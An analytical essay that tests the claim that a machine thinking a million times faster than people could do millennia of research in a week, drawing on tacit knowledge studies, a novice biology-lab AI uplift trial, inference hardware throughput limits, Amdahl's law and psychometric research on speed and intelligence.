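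Encryption shows how much longer it can take to find knowledge than to use it. Suppose someone encrypts a message with a 128-bit key. Anyone who has the key can read the message instantly, so reading it is achievable given the right knowledge. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would still need nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The quickest way to read the message might be to find a weakness in the cipher, but nobody can say in advance whether one exists or how long it would take to find.

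With most scientific questions, unlike guessing keys, a failed attempt usually teaches researchers something about where to look next. The key example shows only that an "achievable" task can take any length of time. Deutsch leaves time out of constructor theory's fundamental statements, which specify which tasks are possible, and hopes to recover it later from tasks that involve clocks. Premise 2 could therefore be true without supporting premise 4, that knowledge grows in proportion to processing.

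### Whether applying knowledge is automatic

Deutsch told Harris that creating knowledge takes effort, but "applying knowledge is automatic". Once somebody had the idea of wearing clothes, the clothes kept people warm without further work. Water now reaches houses through pipes, so nobody has to carry it in pots. If applying knowledge were automatic in general, a machine's power would grow as fast as its knowledge.

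Both examples begin after the hard part of applying the knowledge is over. Pipes deliver water automatically once someone has dug the trenches and laid the pipes. Deutsch says that this "just requires the knowledge of how to install the automatic system", but a city whose engineers all have that knowledge still waits years for a new water main. His claim is true of systems that people have already built, but we can infer little from it about how long it takes to get from a discovery to the first machine that uses it.

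Knowledge can also be hard to transfer. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps a bicycle upright without being able to say how, and someone who has only read the cyclist's best instructions will still fall off. Skill that people have but cannot fully write down is called tacit knowledge.

*The TEA Set* (1974), a study by the sociologist Harry Collins, traced how tacit knowledge spreads among physicists. A Canadian defence laboratory built a new type of gas laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from.

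Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had one, or by hiring people from it. Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the articles left out the need for a short wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode. Physicists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had seen only the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser didn't work.

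In another case, physicists had too much information. A laboratory passed on equations for the exact shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found it impossible to make. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

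Collins added in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on a web page titled *Collins*, that nobody succeeded in building the laser with the help of a middleman, someone who passed on advice without having built one. An AI system that has read every article about a device but has never worked with one is this kind of middleman.

Collins's evidence is less clear-cut than people sometimes suggest. Some of the knowledge was missing because physicists withheld it. One told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done the thing, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some was missing because the builders themselves did not yet understand why their lasers worked. Once somebody had noticed that the wire had to be short, anyone could write that down in one sentence.

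Delays of this kind can still be long. Physicists at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire cylinder vibrates after it is set ringing. The measurement depends on hanging the cylinder so that the support absorbs almost no energy. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody in the West managed to repeat it for about 20 years, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

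This evidence is consistent with Deutsch's proof, since tacit knowledge is knowledge by his definition and the British physicists failed because they lacked it. But the evidence counts against the claim that applying knowledge is automatic, and against the idea that a machine could read all of science in an afternoon and then do whatever scientists can do.

Collins also made a stronger claim, that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state even in principle. His example was algebra, where nobody can list everything a pupil has to understand about the letter *x*, such as that it means the same in chalk as in ink. This would be a serious obstacle if machines could learn only from explicit rules, but language models learned to use *x* from examples, much as pupils do, and now prove theorems with it.

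Language models can even put into words some things that experts leave unsaid. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to work out how expert tutors decided what to say. They gave it 320 short conversations in which a child made a mistake in mathematics, with replies from a novice tutor and an expert. They then compared its advice with a three-step guide that an earlier team had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

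They then showed either the experts' guide or the model's advice to people with no experience of teaching mathematics. Without any guidance, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. With the experts' guide the gap was 0.43 points, and with the model's advice it disappeared. GPT-4o marked the replies, though its marks were checked against human tutors' marks on a sample. Most of the improvement was in how caring the replies were. The two groups' replies did not differ significantly in usefulness.

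The model succeeded only when it was given the experts' conversations. When Cho and colleagues asked it for advice without them, the results were no better than with the experts' guide. A model can learn from tutoring by text because the text is a complete record of the work. Hanging a sapphire cylinder leaves a much poorer record, and a faster model would not improve it.

### A trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory

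In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a machine's knowledge lets people do things they couldn't do before. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

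For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to produce, but participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They began with a warm-up task, measuring out tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type that laboratories often use. The final task was measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

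Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
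| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The group with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a model that pools all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

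The trial makes a very large effect of AI unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models helped novices far more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast suggests that answers good enough for a test do not automatically lead to results in the lab, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and participants were different.

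The poor laboratory results have two explanations, with different consequences for premise 2. The first is that the models lacked the necessary knowledge. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may be why the AI group did no better at assembling DNA. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so this part of the result is probably out of date. The second is that the novices could not apply the models' knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how someone holds a flask. Better models could help here too, for example by using a camera to detect and correct mistakes, but people would still have to practise.

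The trial is also some evidence that tacit knowledge is not a high barrier. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a teacher at the bench. More than half of the group without AI managed it in eight weeks. They had no teacher, but they did have videos, unlimited attempts and a well-stocked laboratory.

Britain's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with its help. Hong and colleagues would also expect AI to have a large effect on writing a plan. In their own trial, some novices succeeded at laboratory tasks with AI, but about as many succeeded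 without it. Nobody has yet published a trial of this size with the models of late 2026, or with trained biologists.

### Why almost nothing improved for tens of thousands of years

Deutsch has a historical argument that also bears on premise 4. He told Harris that people have existed for 50,000 to 200,000 years, and that for nearly all of that time nothing improved within anyone's lifetime. Tools changed so slowly that experts cannot distinguish objects made thousands of years apart. Yet these people were as capable of creative thought as people are now. Deutsch concludes that they lacked the right culture, above all a tradition of criticism, in which people may question what they have inherited and keep what survives. Several societies started such a tradition, but he thinks only the one that began in the European Enlightenment has lasted.

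Easter Island is one of Deutsch's examples of a society that stopped changing. The Times Higher Education review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* contrasts two explanations of the island's fate. The broadcaster David Attenborough blamed the destruction of its environment. Deutsch prefers the view of the mathematician Jacob Bronowski, who saw the island's rows of similar statues as the work of people who had never learned how to change.

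If Deutsch is right, the argument is a strong objection to the idea that thinking produces knowledge at a fixed rate. A band of people from 60,000 years ago whose brains and surroundings ran a million times faster for a week would live through about 20,000 years. At the rate of progress usual in their time, they would finish with much the same stone tools they started with.

One weakness of this argument is that very few people existed to do the thinking. Suppose, as a rough guess, that three million people were alive at any time during 150,000 years of prehistory. They lived a total of 450 billion years, which the eight billion people alive today will match in 56 years. Prehistoric people also spent most of their time finding food. A shortage of thinking may therefore explain part of the stagnation.

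Population size can't explain all of the difference in progress. England had about five million people in the seventeenth century, so they lived roughly 500 million years in total over that century, about a nine-hundredth of the prehistoric total. In that time they produced Newton's laws of motion, the discovery that blood circulates and the first scientific journal in English. They started with books, instruments and the accumulated knowledge of much of Europe and Asia. This supports Deutsch's view that knowledge matters more than the number of brains, though it doesn't show that the tradition of criticism in particular made the difference.

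The other weakness is Deutsch's assumption that processing power stayed the same while culture changed. Earlier in the conversation with Harris, he said that people have been increasing their memory and computing speed for thousands of years with language and writing. Someone with a pen can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do unaided. By that standard, prehistoric people had less processing power than their descendants as well as less knowledge, and we can't tell from history alone how much each shortage mattered.

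Harris's machine would begin with everything in the world's libraries and the critical habits of a good research team, so the stagnation of prehistory is no reason to think it would get nowhere. But that stagnation does raise the question of whether the machine would keep those habits through 20,000 years of its own time, with nobody outside fast enough to point out its mistakes.

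## How much faster than people machines think

Harris's factor of a million comes from comparing the parts of brains with the parts of computers. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second. An ordinary processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, which is ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while wires and optical fibres carry them at around 200 million metres a second, nearly two million times faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives ratios of ten million and two million in its summary of Bostrom's book, and Harris's "about a million" is more cautious than either.

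The ratio depends heavily on what we compare. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average firing rate of a neuron in the cortex at only a few spikes a second. At four spikes a second instead of 200, the processor is 500 million times as fast. But a neuron does more each time it fires than a transistor does each time it switches. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, so an average neuron combines signals from about 1,000 others. A transistor only turns on or off, and a chip needs well over a thousand of them to multiply two three-digit numbers.

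### Why fast parts do not make fast thought

People can recognise an object in about half a second. Even a neuron that fires 200 times a second can fire only 100 times in that time, so the brain has to recognise the object in about 100 steps. It can do this in so few steps because millions of neurons work on each one at once.

A language model has many more steps to complete. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally has to finish one before starting the next. For each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, often around a hundred, and each layer needs the results of the one before. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. The chips do most of these in parallel, but a long chain of them still has to run in order.

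Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, a page from a company that tests commercial models, lists the output speed of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as 71 tokens a second, or one every 14 milliseconds. In that time, a two-gigahertz processor completes 28 million clock cycles, while a fast neuron fires about three times. The electronics are therefore millions of times faster than neurons, but the work of producing each token takes up nearly all of that speed advantage.

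### Machine output compared with speech

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, since an English word averages about one and a third tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 30 times faster than speech, and one that writes 1,000 is about 300 times faster. A millionfold lead would take about 3.3 million tokens a second in one stream, a continuous sequence in which each token can build on all the earlier ones.

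The table compares some measured speeds with that of Harris's machine. The three June figures come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking based on Artificial Analysis data.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Talking time matched in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 71 | 21 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (June 2026) | 222 | 67 | 1.3 years |
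| gpt-oss-120b (June 2026) | 358 | 107 | 2.1 years |
| Mercury 2 (June 2026) | 1,075 | 323 | 6.2 years |
| Harris's machine | 3,300,000 | 1,000,000 | 19,200 years |

These speeds vary with the day and the provider. Another September snapshot from Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second. AI := Driven (2026), a website that tracks model releases, reports a company figure of 1,009 tokens a second for Mercury 2 and an independent measurement of about 655. Mercury 2 is unusual because it drafts many tokens at once and then revises them together over several passes. It therefore needs fewer sequential steps, but it is less capable than the leading models.

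Customers can pay more to run some Claude models up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change in what the models can do, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, Anthropic charges 80 dollars per million output tokens in fast mode, twice the standard price given in its *Claude Fable 5.2*. At 30 times the speed of speech, a single stream would need more than 600 years to get through Harris's 20,000 years of intellectual work.

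### Whether people think faster than they talk

Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that people don't think much faster than they can talk, which would make speech a reasonable yardstick for the speed of thought. They collected measurements from most of the past century of how many bits of information people handle per second. One bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. A fast typist types ten characters a second, and English carries about one bit per character, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

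The fingers may limit a typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, because the studying needs little movement. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 65 bits at just under 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The activities in the survey range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister settle on 10 as a rough figure for human behaviour in general.

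The senses are far faster than thought. The millions of light-sensitive cone cells in one eye work in parallel and can together pass on more than a billion bits a second. But people seem able to follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider their possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister regard the slowness of thought as an unsolved puzzle, since a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second.

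If we measure information as we did for the typist, a token carries about four bits, so 100 tokens a second is nearly 400 bits a second, almost 40 times the human rate. That is close to the factor of 30 estimated from speech, but the two estimates are hardly independent, because both depend on how fast people produce English. Zheng and Meister's table also includes an estimate of 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages. Taken at face value, that would reduce the machine's lead to a factor of about ten, but the study that produced it counted information in a way that would also raise the machine's rate.

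A more serious problem with using bits is that, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task. A typist who hits a key harder adds nothing to it. By the same rule, a chess player who thinks for 20 minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced only about five bits. Ten bits a second is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast people can act on quick tasks, but a poor measure of how much they think.

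Comparing speeds by counting words can mislead just as badly. GPT-6 Astra could type out an 80,000-word doctoral thesis in about 25 minutes. A student takes three years or more, which makes the model over 60,000 times faster by this measure. But the student spends most of those years reading, trying things out and throwing away drafts, and a model doing the same work would also write far more than 80,000 words. The error can also go in the other direction. A mathematician may see at a glance that a diagram is wrong, while a model needs a page of reasoning to find the mistake.

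A machine can also run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, which multiplies the machine's advantage in any weekly comparison by about four. Corrections like these could easily change the estimate by a factor of ten in either direction, and perhaps by more for some kinds of work, but 30 and a million differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

### What limits a single stream

Much of the delay comes from memory. A model's parameters sit in memory beside the processor, and in the simplest design the chip has to read all of them for every token. The memory of a leading chip in 2026 delivers about 8 trillion bytes a second, so reading 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes about 12.5 milliseconds. At that rate, a single stream of text can't exceed about 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

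Engineers can get around this in several ways. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A small, fast model can also predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Engineers can also divide the parameters among many chips, so that each chip reads only its share. Eight chips could in principle reach 640 tokens a second.

Chips that share a model have to exchange results before the next layer can start, though. Suppose the model has 100 layers, the chips exchange results twice per layer, and each exchange takes five millionths of a second. The exchanges then take a thousandth of a second per token, which limits the stream to 1,000 tokens a second even if everything else is instant. Végh and Berki (2022) point out in *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* that the time signals take to pass between units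 limits every computing system, including brains.

Tests of real hardware fit this picture. A summary on SemiWiki, a chip industry site, reports that linking 72 chips greatly improves efficiency for very large models, but that the benefit shrinks at very high speeds per user, where the work stays within a group of eight. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accordingly compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

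There is no settled figure for the fastest possible stream, but a millionfold lead would require 3.3 million tokens a second, which leaves 300 billionths of a second for each token. A two-gigahertz chip ticks 600 times in that period, or six times for each layer of a 100-layer model. Reading 100 billion bytes for every token would require the combined memory speed of about 42,000 of the chips described above. Light travels only 90 centimetres in the time available for one layer, and nobody could pack that many chips into so small a space. Faster memory and smaller models would help, but a language model on anything like present hardware will not think a million times faster than a person.

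The factor of a million makes more sense for a machine laid out like a brain, with a separate circuit for every connection, so that it never has to fetch parameters from memory. Good's "ultraparallel" machine was roughly of this kind. Heat would still be a problem. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that used as much energy per step but ran a million times faster would draw 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. Its builders would have to spread it out to keep it cool, so its signals would have further to travel. No known law of physics forbids such a machine, but Harris's comparison of circuits with neurons gives a rough ceiling on its speed, not a forecast of how fast AI systems will think.

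### Many copies at once

A chip can produce far more tokens in total than it can for any one user, because once it has read the parameters, it can use them for many users' next tokens as easily as for one user's. In the example's 12.5 milliseconds, a leading chip could do the arithmetic for nearly 300 tokens. In practice it serves fewer streams, because it also has to read the earlier text of each conversation. Even so, a company gets far more work out of its chips by running many moderately fast streams than one very fast one. WEKA's *Optimizing AI Inference Economics*, an interview published by a data-storage company, compares this to choosing between a public bus and a private jet.

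The industry now measures hardware in these terms. One benchmark described by NVIDIA sets a minimum speed and counts how many AI agents (programs that work through long tasks by themselves) a system can run at once. In another comparison, NVIDIA reports that its newest system produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the one before, with both running at 160 tokens a second for each user, about 48 times the speed of speech.

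Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they had all run a model similar to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. The range is wide because long requests take more work than short ones. This output is equivalent to between 150 million and 6 billion people talking without a pause. Harris's machine would match a million people, so if his figure means throughput, the world's chips already had at least 150 times that capacity.

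The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated for Epoch AI in November 2026 that this capacity, across all AI chips sold to date, had risen 4.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, gives a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the year to the second quarter of 2026. The chips' peak arithmetic speed rose only 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips have better memory and faster links, which matter a great deal when each agent carries a long history. The calculation assumes a history of 262,000 tokens per agent.

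The estimate describes what the hardware could do under ideal conditions. In a check with a real model, one of the newest chips produced only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation of chips will bring a smaller jump than the last. More importantly for the speed argument, the index measures how many requests a chip can serve at the same time. A 4.6-fold rise makes room for many more agents, but it doesn't mean that any one of them thinks 4.6 times faster.

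In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many hours AI agents could run using the chips projected to be produced from 2025 to the end of 2027. Agents using the most capable current models could put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These figures measure only running time. Li and Bye note that agents often work much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies.

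### Why a million copies for a week are not one mind for 20,000 years

How much these copies could achieve in a week depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose that 1 per cent of a research programme consists of steps that each depend on the one before. A million copies working at human speed can share out the other 99 per cent and finish it almost at once. The remaining 1 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole programme goes only 100 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If each copy also thinks 30 times faster than a person, the programme goes 3,000 times faster.

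| Share of the work that must run in sequence | Research done in a week by a million copies at human speed | By a million copies at 30 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 years | 570 years |
| 1% | 1.9 years | 57 years |
| 10% | 10 weeks | 5.7 years |

One mind running a million times faster would do 19,200 years of work in every row, because it speeds up the sequential steps as well as the rest. Nobody knows what share of scientific work is sequential overall, and it surely differs between fields. But even if the share is only a thousandth, a million fast copies would achieve less than a thirtieth of Harris's figure.

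The table also overstates what the copies can do, because it assumes they can divide the work and combine their results without extra effort. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a group has to spend effort on communication, unlike a single mind. The usual advantage of a group is that its members approach a problem in different ways, but one fast mind could try those approaches in turn. A fast enough mind can therefore do whatever the group does, and some things the group can't.

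Adding agents can also make a group perform worse. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report, describes experiments by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent saw only part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups could not gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The number 16 probably doesn't apply to other tasks, since dozens of agents have successfully worked together on checking very long proofs. In that work, though, a program can check each agent's steps, while agents in the flag game could check their guesses only against one another's opinions.

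## Whether intelligence is a single quantity, and whether that quantity is speed

Harris's machine has the same thoughts as a good research team, only sooner. Some psychologists have argued that some people are more intelligent than others because they think faster. If that were true of minds in general, a machine that thought a million times faster would also have much better ideas, and the speed argument would understate what it could achieve. But this would require intelligence to be a single quantity, namely speed.

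### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at arithmetic and at completing patterns of shapes, although these skills have little in common. The British psychologist Charles Spearman studied such links in 1904 and proposed that one general factor, which he called g, contributes to every test score. According to *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023), the most widely accepted model of human abilities has many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities above them and g at the top.

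A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if there is no link and negative if one falls as the other rises. In the simplest version of Spearman's model, a person's score on a test has two parts:

score = λ × g + s

Here g is the person's general ability, and s is whatever helps or hinders them on that test alone. The test's loading, λ, measures how strongly the test depends on g. Psychologists put g and the scores on a common scale, so that loadings normally run from 0 to 1. Since s on one test is unrelated to s on another, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

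Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and patterns at 0.48, and arithmetic and patterns at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for patterns reproduce all three correlations. The loading for vocabulary is the square root of (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42, the product of its two correlations divided by the third.

Three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, so this fit proves little. A fourth test makes it possible to check the model. If a memory test correlates with vocabulary at 0.40, its loading must be 0.5, and the model predicts that it will correlate with arithmetic at 0.35 and with patterns at 0.30. Real data usually depart from some of these predictions. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with one another more than g alone would explain, which is why the accepted model has broad abilities between g and the narrow skills.

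Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that g accounts for. In the example the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average. In *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (2017), the psychologists Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn put the usual figure for real tests at 40 to 50 per cent. They add that different sets of tests yield closely related g factors, and that g predicts success at school and at work, health and length of life.

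However, g describes differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, test scores would not correlate and there would be no g, but people would be no less intelligent.

### How one factor can arise without one mechanism

Speed is an obvious candidate for a common cause behind g, but the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any common cause. If each test draws at random on ten of 20 unrelated mental processes, two tests will share five on average, so their scores will typically correlate at about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor, even though no process takes part in every test.

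Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea in their process overlap theory, published in 2016. They added that some processes are involved in far more tests than others, especially those that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. These processes also act as a bottleneck. A person with excellent spatial ability can still fail a puzzle about shapes if they lose track of which rules they have already tried.

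Mutualism, a theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains g by the way abilities develop. A child who reads well learns more from an arithmetic book, and a child who reasons well gets more out of reading. In a version with only two abilities, x and y, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone, plus a fraction m of the other:

x = K₁ + m × y

y = K₂ + m × x

Even if the starting limits K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated among children, the final abilities will correlate. If the two limits have the same variance, the correlation is 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.25, this is 0.47, which is typical of real tests.

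The theories differ on what greater speed would improve. If g were a single mechanism and that mechanism were speed, making someone faster would improve everything they did. In the mutualism equations, the final levels depend on K₁, K₂ and m but not on how fast the child learns. A child who developed a million times faster would reach the same levels a million times sooner. If process overlap is correct, speed helps only where lack of time is the bottleneck. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, treat the choice between a few very general processes and a network of separate ones as an open question.

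### Whether quicker people are more intelligent

Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of the study of individual differences, measured people's reaction times. The idea that intelligence is linked to mental speed suffered a setback in 1901, when Clark Wissler found that Columbia University students' scores on simple mental tests correlated neither with their grades nor with one another. Mashburn and colleagues note that the students were an elite group, which probably hid some of the link, but the result discouraged researchers from pursuing the idea for decades.

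Interest revived after William Hick showed in 1952 that reaction time rises in a straight line with the number of bits of information. His participants pressed a button when the matching lamp lit up, and each doubling of the number of lamps added one bit and about the same delay. In 1964, Roth found that people with higher intelligence scores had a shorter delay per bit, with a correlation of −0.39.

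*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants in all. The average correlation between intelligence and measures of speed was −0.24, as Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2015) report in *Decomposing the relationship between mental speed and mental abilities*. The square of that correlation is about 0.06, so speed accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in intelligence. The correlation tends to be stronger for harder tasks, going from about −0.22 when people respond to a single signal to about −0.4 when they choose between eight.

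A reaction time, though, includes the time it takes to see the signal, decide what to do and move a finger. A 2017 study by Schubert and colleagues used scalp electrodes to separate some of these stages. They analysed data from 122 people aged 18 to 60, who did three very easy tasks in two sessions about eight months apart. Participants pressed the key under a cross, judged whether a digit had been in a list they had just seen, and decided whether two letters matched. The electrodes picked up a series of electrical responses, starting about a tenth of a second after each signal. The last response measured, the P300, came a third of a second or more after the signal and seems to reflect attention and the updating of memory. In a separate session, participants took a long set of intelligence tests.

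The timing of the later responses correlated with g at −0.89 and accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in intelligence. People with higher scores had faster later responses, but their earliest responses came slightly later, so their brains were not faster in every respect, as they would be if their nerve fibres simply carried signals faster everywhere. Schubert and colleagues nevertheless concluded that general intelligence is "little more than the speed of higher-order processing".

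Their intelligence tests included some tests of speed, which could make the result partly circular. But when they used only tests of reasoning, the correlation was still −0.83.

A more serious problem is how Schubert and colleagues arrived at −0.89. Timings of brain responses are very noisy, and noise makes the raw correlation weaker than the true one. Suppose the true correlation were −0.60, the timing had a reliability (the share of variation in a measurement that isn't random error) of 0.48, and the intelligence test had a reliability of 0.90. The raw correlation would then be only −0.39. They used a statistical model to estimate the correlation without the noise, which is reasonable, but the result depends on the model and is imprecise in a sample of 122.

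Schubert, Hagemann and two other colleagues then tried to repeat the finding with 148 new people. *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?* (Schubert, Löffler and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations from −0.49 to −0.78, depending on which of several defensible methods they used to process the recordings. On average, the timing of the later responses accounted for 35 per cent of the differences in intelligence. The team now thinks −0.89 was probably an overestimate. Part of the drop could be because more than half of the new participants were university students, whose abilities may vary less than other people's.

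The table gives the strength of each correlation without its sign. Inspection time is how long people need to see two lines to tell which is longer, and the task doesn't require a quick response.

| Measure of speed | Correlation with intelligence | Share of differences accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 172 studies | 0.24 | 6% |
| Reaction speed in three tasks (2017) | 0.43 | 18% |
| Inspection time | about 0.50 | 25% |
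| Later brain responses (2017) | 0.89 | 79% |
| Later brain responses (2023) | 0.49 to 0.78 | 24% to 61% |

Speed is linked to intelligence, substantially for some measures, but it may not be the cause. Mashburn and colleagues describe two similar studies that reached opposite conclusions. In 2002 Conway and others found that the control of attention predicted reasoning ability but processing speed did not. In 2019 Frischkorn and others found that speed predicted intelligence but their measures of attention did not. Mashburn and colleagues favour attention as the more basic cause. On their view, intelligent people are quick at dull tasks because they can stay focused on them.

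### Speeding people up with nicotine

The most direct way to find out whether speed causes intelligence is to make people faster and test them again. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter*. A conference abstract on the work, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports that 47 people each took part both with nicotine, absorbed through the skin, and with a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

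Nicotine made people faster at checking whether a digit had been in a list, and their P300 brain responses came sooner. The researchers found no effect on intelligence scores and concluded that speed does not cause intelligence. They suggested that some feature of brain structure makes people both quick and intelligent.

That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. The difference in intelligence scores was nearly significant, with a p-value of 0.078, which means that if nicotine had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 8 per cent of the time. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores and 8 per cent of the variation in reaction times, so the effect that the researchers treat as absent was more than half the size of the one they accept. Neither abstract reports whether people scored higher with nicotine or with the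 placebo. If they scored higher with nicotine, the trial came close to supporting the theory it is supposed to refute, but if they scored lower, it counts against the theory more heavily than the researchers claim.

The trial was also small for the effect it was meant to detect. IQ scores have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. If nicotine made people faster by a third of a standard deviation, and the correlation of 0.43 between reaction speed and intelligence was entirely due to speed, IQ would rise by about two points (0.33 × 0.43 × 15). A trial with 47 people could easily miss that. If the correlation of 0.89 were entirely causal, the rise would be more than four points and much harder to miss. The trial is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that speed helps a little than against the claim that intelligence is almost entirely speed.

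In an earlier experiment, reported in *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), people scored significantly higher on a difficult pattern-completion test in a session with smoking than in one without. But people know whether they are smoking, so their expectations could have affected their scores. Regular smokers may also think less clearly when they go without a cigarette, in which case the difference would show the harm done by withdrawal rather than a benefit of speed. The double-blind trial is better evidence because it at least removes the problem of expectations.

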